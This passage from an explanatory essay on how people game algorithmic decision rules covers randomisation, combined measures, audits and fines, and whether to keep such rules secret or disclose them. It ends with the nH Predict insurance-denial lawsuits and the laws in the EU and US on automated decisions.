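They also tried a cheaper source of estimates, asking 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. These predictions correlated only loosely with the measured costs (0.30). In simulations, a rule based on them still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that the measured costs brought for income, but no improvement for intelligence.

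Lv and colleagues warn that people may also respond less rationally than the formula assumes. Estimating costs from behaviour partly corrects for this, because someone who overlooks an easy trick looks the same in the data as someone who finds it hard. But the estimate may stop being accurate if the person who overlooked the trick later discovers it.

### Drawing the rule at random

A decision-maker that can't measure how hard a signal is to manipulate might make its rule unpredictable instead, but Björkegren and colleagues point out that this uncertainty reduces manipulation only if people dislike risk. Suppose a lender tosses a coin to decide whether each call is worth $2 or nothing. Each call is worth $1 on average, so an applicant who cares only about her average gain will make as many extra calls as if the lender had announced that each was worth $1.

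Choosing at random what to measure works better when everything that might be measured is worth doing. If an exam always has ten questions on fractions, a student can neglect geometry. If the examiner instead picks topics at random from the whole syllabus, the best preparation is to learn all of it. A lender that chooses at random between counting calls and counting texts doesn't get a similar benefit, because making more calls or sending more texts doesn't make anyone a better borrower.

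Random draws can also help a decision-maker learn which rule to use. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies a lender that faces applicants one at a time and has a list of possible rules. Each applicant can change her features in certain ways, and the lender sees only the final features.

The lender can reveal the rule it has drawn before the applicant responds, or hide it until afterwards. Hutton and colleagues cite a proof by Ahmadi and colleagues that revealing it is better, although hiding it sounds safer. If the lender hides the rule, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best rule can grow in proportion to the number of applicants, whereas revealing the rule lets the lender keep that growth slower.

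Announcing a randomly chosen rule before applicants respond can help a lender learn which rules are accurate. Suppose the lender has 1,000 candidate rules and expects 10,000 applicants, and one of the rules would make no mistakes even after applicants change their features in response to it. The lender picks about 2.6% of applicants at random and tells them it will accept them whatever their features. These applicants have no reason to change anything, so the lender sees their true features and can discard every rule that would have judged them wrongly. For each of the other applicants, it draws one of the remaining rules and announces it. If the lender hid its random choices, even the applicants it was about to accept would have a reason to manipulate their features.

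Leaving aside constant factors, the expected number of mistakes is

√(T × log n)

where T is the number of applicants and n the number of rules. This comes to about 260, while a lender that tried each rule until it failed could make 999 mistakes. The advantage fades with time. At around 145,000 applicants the formula gives 1,000 mistakes, and Hutton and colleagues prove that over a long enough sequence randomising can't beat the known lower limit on mistakes for methods that don't randomise. If no rule on the list is perfect, a related method keeps the mistakes beyond those of the best rule to the same order, which is as good as a lender could achieve if nobody manipulated anything.

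In the model, the lender knows which changes are possible and eventually learns whether every applicant was qualified, including those it rejected. Real lenders don't learn this about people they reject, so the method is better suited to spam filtering, where someone can check the rejected messages. Accepting everyone from time to time is also practical for a spam filter but would be expensive for a lender.

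Random rules can be hard to defend to the people they affect, because two identical applicants may get different answers. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) lists randomisation among the ways to limit gaming, along with secrecy and choosing the measure only after people have acted. Manheim warns that designers have to weigh resistance to gaming against other qualities, such as fairness, simplicity and quick feedback. For example, a student who learns how her teacher graded her only after the term has ended can't use the grades to improve during it.

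### Using several measures

Spreading the weight over several measures gives people less reason to manipulate each one. Suppose the lender has a second model that doesn't use calls and puts a weight of $2 on each weekly deposit into a savings account. It predicts equally well, and deposits are as hard to manipulate as calls. If the lender averages the two models, each call and each deposit is worth $1 instead of $2.

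An applicant with a c of 0.25 used to make eight extra calls and gain $16. She now makes four extra calls and four extra deposits, and gains $8. For an applicant with a c of 1, the gain falls from $4 to $2. After the lender subtracts the average gain, its errors shrink from $6 in each direction to $3. Hennessy and Goodhart prove that averaging two models that are equally costly to game reduces what people spend on manipulation, and that the saving grows with the distance between the models' weights. The saving reaches half when the models share no features, as in this example.

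The saving depends on each change being harder than the last. If everyone can add one call and one deposit with little effort but can't add more, applicants will do both. Under the average, they gain $1 from the call and $1 from the deposit, which is the same $2 they gained from a single call under the first model.

The measures must also require separate effort to fake, as with the restaurant's ratings and visitor numbers. In Kenya, paying people for missed incoming calls also led them to send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring. But only about 5% of such side effects on other behaviours were statistically significant, roughly what chance would produce, so there was little evidence that gaming one behaviour usually changes others.

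Adding measures helps only if they track the target. Manheim gives the example of judging basketball players by a combination of height, athleticism, skill and experience instead of height alone. He expects the combination to do better but calls it only a partial solution unless the designer understands what causes good play. He also suggests that designers imagine how people would game a proposed metric before adopting it. A lender could also pay a few employees to try to game the metric.

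### Checking what people report

The remaining option is to make data harder to falsify. This applies to information that people report themselves, such as their income, hours of work or possessions. A lender gains nothing by verifying phone calls, because an applicant who phoned her friends all evening to improve her score really did make the calls.

Björkegren and colleagues cite a study by Banerjee and colleagues of false reporting. After a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people underreported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, to seem poorer. An official could detect this by visiting the home, but visiting every home would cost far more than asking a question.

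Occasional checks can deter false statements if the penalty is large. Suppose a false statement gets an applicant a loan worth $50 to her, and the lender checks one application in ten. If she lies, she has a 90% chance of gaining $50, so the lie is worth $45 on average before any fine. Since she has only a 10% chance of being fined, the fine has to exceed $450 to outweigh that gain. If the lender checked half of all applications, a fine of just over $50 would be enough. Rare checks therefore require large fines, which add little deterrence for applicants too poor to pay them.

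Penalties also fit into the formula for a strategy-robust rule. Replace calls in the first example with hours of work that applicants state on a form, at the same weight of $2 and with the same costs of manipulation, which might come from forging a timesheet. The lender checks one form in ten and charges $5 times the square of the number of false hours. The expected fine adds 1 to everyone's c, so an applicant now overstates her hours by

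β / (c + 1)

With the fine, applicants who used to add eight hours add 1.6, and those who used to add two add one. After the lender subtracts the average increase, its errors fall from $6 in each direction to $0.60. The fine helps so much because it is the same for everyone, which makes differences in gaming ability matter less. It also lets the lender keep a high weight on an informative feature.

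This assumes the check is accurate, which Robodebt's was not. An inaccurate check punishes honest people and gives them a reason to avoid applying. Even with an accurate check, a decision-maker has to distinguish lies from mistakes, and people with irregular work or poor paperwork make more mistakes.

The people who check applications may also have something to gain, as local officials in Colombia probably did. Björkegren and colleagues cite Niehaus and colleagues, who found that when officials are corruptible, adding indicators of poverty can send benefits to the wrong people more often, because eligibility becomes harder to verify. An agency that doesn't trust its staff may therefore do better with a few facts that an outsider can confirm than with a long list that is harder for applicants to game.

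## Secrecy, disclosure and the decision-maker's own interests

Fair Isaac, the company behind the best-known American credit score, keeps its exact formula secret, partly to make it harder to game. Many lenders, insurers and public agencies treat their own rules the same way. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Disclosing a decision rule lets people game it.
2. Gaming makes the decisions worse.
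3. Secrecy prevents this at an acceptable cost.

Manipulation of Colombia's poverty score rose sharply after officials received the formula, which supports the claim that disclosure enables gaming. But none of the premises is true of every system, and the decision-makers who rely on them may have their own reasons to avoid scrutiny.

### When disclosure leads to gaming

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only when four conditions are met. The proxy must be loose enough to be gamed, the disclosed information must concern something people can change, the change must be worth the effort, and it must raise a person's score without making them more deserving.

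Much of what a lender could disclose doesn't meet these conditions. For example, the lender could publish that it counts a loan as repaid if the borrower clears it within ninety days, or say which past loans it used to train its model. Applicants can't change either of these, just as they can't change their age or an old conviction. If a model combines hundreds of features, applicants may not be able to work out what to change even from a full list. But people can pool what they learn. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers who used online forums to find loopholes in the company's system, which Uber then kept closing.

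Gaming lowers the quality of decisions by definition, but people can also use what they learn about a rule to correct its errors or to improve themselves. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that gaming is no reason to hide a very inaccurate proxy, because it leads to so many wrongful refusals that people's responses may do as much good as harm. This conclusion seems too quick, because the result also depends on who responds, and the people with the best advisers may not be the ones the rule wrongly refused.

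### How secrecy can reduce accuracy

People also try to work out secret rules. In Germany, a campaign collected credit records from volunteers to reverse-engineer the formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study what happens when applicants act on such guesses. They define the *price of opacity* as

error rate when people guess the rule − error rate when people know it

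A small mistake about where the threshold lies can have a large effect. In the earlier lending example, a public threshold of 60 lets in exactly the applicants with true scores of 50 or more, because each will raise their score by up to 10 points. If the lender keeps the threshold secret and everyone believes it is 58, applicants with true scores between 48 and 58 raise their scores to 58, and those between 58 and 60 do nothing. The lender refuses both groups, and so wrongly refuses 10 in every 100 applicants. If everyone believes the threshold is 62, those with true scores between 50 and 52 don't try to reach it, and the lender wrongly refuses 2 in every 100.

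Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose result depends on whether the rule is secret would be approved under a public rule and refused under a secret one. Secrecy therefore corrects a mistake if the person is unqualified and creates one if she is qualified. It can't correct more mistakes than the public rule makes, so if the share of people affected is more than twice the public rule's error rate, secrecy must make the decisions less accurate overall.

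This result assumes that the lender designed its rule for people who know it. A lender that ignores gaming and sets its threshold at 50 can benefit from secrecy. If everyone believes the threshold is 48, nobody with a true score below 50 reaches 50, and the lender avoids all the mistakes it would make if the threshold were public.

Ghalme and colleagues also tested their theory on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending website. When simulated borrowers knew the rule, a method that anticipates gaming was about as accurate as an ordinary model on data that nobody had gamed. When each borrower had to infer the rule from a few other people's results, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points. Even with 4,096 examples each, accuracy was about 4 points lower. Borrowers with few social connections had less to learn from. One would have qualified with her true record, but almost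 everyone she knew had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her record and lost the loan. The loan requests were real, but the researchers simulated the borrowers' responses and treated the website's risk ratings as the truth instead of observing who repaid.

Publishing a rule can also help by destroying a signal that good candidates rely on too much. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models an employer that uses both a qualification, which makes people more productive, and a hidden signal that is only correlated with talent. Suppose the salary is 5 and half the applicants are able. Able workers produce 8 and the others produce nothing, but a qualification adds 2 to anyone's output. Earning it takes 3 units of effort for able workers and 6 for the others. The hidden signal is wearing glasses, which 80% of able applicants do, compared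 with 20% of the others.

If the rule is secret, an able applicant has an 80% chance of getting the job without doing anything, which is worth 4 to her on average. Getting the qualification would leave her with only 2, even if it guaranteed her the job, so nobody gets it. From every 100 applicants, the employer hires 40 able workers and 10 others, for a profit of 70. If the employer publishes the rule, everyone puts on glasses and the signal becomes useless. Able workers now need the qualification to stand out, and the others find it too hard to get. The employer hires the 50 able workers and makes a profit of 250.

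Applicants lose from this change because an able worker's average gain falls from 4 to 2 and everyone else's falls from 1 to 0. Wang, Huang and colleagues find that in most cases where the employer prefers disclosure, applicants prefer secrecy. If the qualification is only slightly easier for able workers, everyone may get it, and the employer then benefits only if the qualification raises productivity enough. Wang, Huang and colleagues also assume that nobody can guess the hidden signal, whereas guessing causes the trouble in Ghalme and colleagues' model.

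Both papers prove that secrecy can make decisions worse, but neither shows how often it does. In Björkegren and colleagues' experiment with people in Kenya, disclosure made both standard and strategy-robust rules less accurate. Whether secrecy protects accuracy therefore needs testing for each system.

### Why the decision-maker's word is not enough

A lender that wrongly refuses a loan loses some interest income, while the applicant may lose a business. Cofone and Strandburg describe this as a principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts on a principal's behalf but has different interests and better information. They treat the public as the principal and decision-makers as its agents. Public agencies clearly have this role, and Cofone and Strandburg argue that private lenders and employers do too, because laws against discrimination and unfair treatment give them duties to the public.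 Readers who reject that description of private firms can still accept the argument, which requires only that a firm doesn't bear all the losses its mistakes cause.

A decision-maker's own interests can affect the design of a rule. It may choose a cheap proxy because outsiders can't tell how much better it could have done. It may also try hardest to avoid the errors that attract blame. People will criticise a court that releases someone who reoffends, but few will notice when it holds a defendant unnecessarily. Automation doesn't remove these incentives. Amazon once trained a CV-screening system on records of its own past hiring, and the system disadvantaged women. The bias now came from the choice of training data rather than from individual managers' choices.

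The same interests affect what the decision-maker is willing to disclose. An agency that wants to hide a poor proxy can justify secrecy by saying that applicants would game the rule if they knew it. This may be true, since a proxy only loosely related to what it is meant to measure is easier to game.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that high-quality proxies, which make few mistakes of any kind, are usually hard to game because they normally have a real connection to the target, as with the charity that looks for years of regular volunteering. They make an exception for accurate proxies whose connection to the target is incidental. Suppose only members of a gang use a certain hideout. Anyone seen entering it is almost certainly a member, but if the gang learns that the police are watching, it can meet elsewhere or invite outsiders to parties there. Cofone and Strandburg propose a presumption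 that an accurate proxy is safe to disclose unless the decision-maker can explain why its connection to the target is this fragile.

The exception may be wider than Cofone and Strandburg suggest. Machine-learning models use whatever predicts the outcome, whether or not the relationship is causal, and a low error rate measured while a rule is secret doesn't show how the rule would perform once public. They also accept that a secret, gameable proxy is sometimes the best available, because a better one would be too difficult or expensive to build.

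### Error profiles as a trigger for disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg propose that decision-makers publish an *error profile* as a way to decide when a claim of secrecy deserves a closer look. The profile shows how often a rule refuses people who deserve approval and how often it approves people who don't, both overall and for each social group. Nobody can use these figures to game the rule. The table applies the idea to four invented systems.

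| System | Deserving people refused | Undeserving people approved | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors for anyone | 2% | 3% | No need for further disclosure to check the design |
| Lopsided errors | 25% | 4% | The decision-maker must justify the imbalance |
| More errors for one group | Group A: 5%; group B: 25% | Group A: 5%; group B: 25% | It must explain the gap or disclose more |
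| Opposite errors | Group A: 5%; group B: 25% | Group A: 25%; group B: 5% | The same, with stronger suspicion of bias |

In the last system, if half of each group deserves approval, both groups have an overall error rate of 15%. An auditor who looked only at that figure would miss that the mistakes mostly help group A and mostly harm group B. Cofone and Strandburg point to this pattern in the COMPAS risk assessment tool, which had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants but more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend.

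A rule that makes one kind of error much more often than the other can be justified. Refusing food aid to a hungry family is probably worse than giving it to one that could manage without, so a good rule might approve too many people by design. The balance of errors also helps test the decision-maker's claims about gaming. If the decision-maker has done little about the many undeserving people its rule already approves, its sudden concern that disclosure would add a few more is suspicious.

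The main difficulty with an error profile is that it requires knowing which decisions were right, and a lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. An error profile based on costs would also have made the hospital algorithm look fair. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly, and they treat a decision-maker's failure to produce any estimate as a warning sign. Unequal errors don't prove bias, since they can come from real differences in repayment or reoffending rates. The profile is therefore more useful for prompting further questions than for deciding whether a system is biased.

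### Different information for different audiences

A decision-maker can disclose more without publishing the formula. Cofone and Strandburg propose a system in which it would first make public the information that no one can game, such as the model's error profile, the sources of its training data and the outcome it predicts. If this information raised concerns that the decision-maker couldn't answer, it would have to release more.

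An independent auditor or expert agency could examine the riskier details, such as the weights and code, without passing them on to applicants. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to show these details to the other side's lawyers and experts but forbid them to share what they see. An applicant mostly needs to know which facts counted against her, so that she can correct any errors or improve.

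Auditors and agencies that receive restricted disclosures have interests too. An auditor who depends on a lender for repeat business may be reluctant to criticise it, and an agency that bought a system may not want to learn that it works badly. Restricted disclosure also leaves applicants to trust a check they can't see. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge these problems and treat full publication as the ideal, with disclosure to smaller audiences for details that people could actually exploit.

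### The lawsuits over nH Predict

Medicare Advantage insurers use automated tools to help decide what care to pay for. One is nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the tool compares the patient with a database of about six million others. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built the tool, and Humana, another large insurer, was also a naviHealth customer.

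Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to refuse care that its policies covered. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, though about 90% of appeals succeeded. JD Supra's *AI Litigation Insights* describes the same allegations in a separate case against Humana.

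Potter also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's prediction, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. These claims come from journalists' reporting on the documents, and no court has yet made a finding on them.

The courts have so far decided only which claims can continue and what evidence the companies must hand over. The Minnesota judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims go ahead (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). The contract claims depend on what the company promised, and the plaintiffs point to plan documents that said clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026). Allowing a claim to continue means only that the plaintiffs could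 win if they prove their allegations.

Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that a magistrate judge granted, fully or in part, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document requests in March 2026. On September 1, the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). By then, the court had not decided whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected patients or whether nH Predict had caused wrongful refusals.

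The Humana case is at a similar stage. In August 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky let claims of fraud and breach of contract continue. *Judge* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the claims survived because they mainly concern whether the contract allowed AI in claims review, not whether particular patients were entitled to benefits under Medicare law. The court was still setting the schedule in July 2026.

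The risk of gaming would be a weak excuse for keeping such a tool secret, because a patient can't change his age or injury to get more days of care. A rehabilitation centre that earns more from longer stays might exaggerate how slowly he is recovering. That could justify showing the exact weights only to auditors, but not hiding how often the tool is wrong. The insurer saves money on each day it refuses, while the patient bears the consequences of a mistake. Cofone and Strandburg worry about this sort of conflict. The plaintiffs won their order for documents more than two years after they sued, which was too late to help Lokken.

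### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Insurers and agencies often answer such criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors who reviewed the algorithm's scores corrected very little of its bias. Reviewers may defer to a score because they trust it, lack the time to check it, or work for an employer that punishes disagreement.

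naviHealth's reported target would have discouraged disagreement. If it applied to each patient, a reviewer could have changed a predicted stay of 20 days by only about five hours. If it applied to the average, a reviewer who gave one patient five more days would have had to take most of them from others. The average stay of similar patients, a rough proxy for one person's needs, would then have become a quota.

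Cigna, another insurer, faces a lawsuit over a system called PxDx. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that the system let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If so, the doctors can't have read the patients' files.

A reviewer can improve on a score only if they have enough time, the authority to change the decision, and information that the score leaves out. An insurer could test whether its reviewers catch errors by sometimes showing them a deliberately wrong prediction and counting how many notice before the decision takes effect.

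### What appeals reveal

Successful appeals are evidence of mistakes, but they don't give a tool's error rate. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, and some win because they send documents the insurer had not seen.

According to figures cited by Potter, insurers across Medicare Advantage denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. If these rates were exactly 12% and 80%, and every appeal was decided correctly, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.6%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 97.6%, if every unappealed denial was wrong.

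The figures in the nH Predict lawsuits are even less informative. If patients appealed 0.2% of denials and won 90% of those appeals, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The "90% error rate" quoted online is therefore a misreading, though the true rate could still be very high.

An insurer could narrow the range by having independent doctors review 1,000 randomly chosen denials that nobody appealed. If they found 200 mistakes, the error rate among such denials would probably be within about 2.5 percentage points of 20%. But the insurer has little financial reason to commission such a review. If it wrongly denied 1,000 claims worth $10,000 each, and patients appealed and won at the 2023 rates, it would pay 96 of the claims and keep about $9 million that it owed. A penalty for each successful appeal would help, but it would have to be large to make up for the patients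 who never appeal.

### What the law requires

The European Union's main rules in force come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. When a company relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such a decision, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

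The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder for companies to avoid these rights. In December 2023 it ruled that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so Article 22 can apply even when a person at the lender signs off. In February 2025, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, it held that a company must explain in understandable terms how it used a person's data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Cofone and Strandburg cite *CK* as an example of disclosure to a trusted third party.

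The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in credit, hiring and public benefits. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to December 2027. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but its practical effect is uncertain while the rules for those systems are delayed.

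The United States has no general right to an explanation or human review of automated decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people refused credit to the specific reasons, however complicated the lender's model is, but not to human review. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will require many businesses that automate significant decisions to explain them on request and to let people opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a human.

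Medicare Advantage patients have stronger protection. Since 2024, federal rules have required insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, and a physician or another qualified professional must review a denial before the insurer issues it. If the insurer rejects an appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer. Since January 2026, insurers have also had to give a specific reason when they refuse to approve care in advance, and to publish each year how many such requests they deny and how many they approve after an appeal. These figures don't show how many unappealed denials were wrong.
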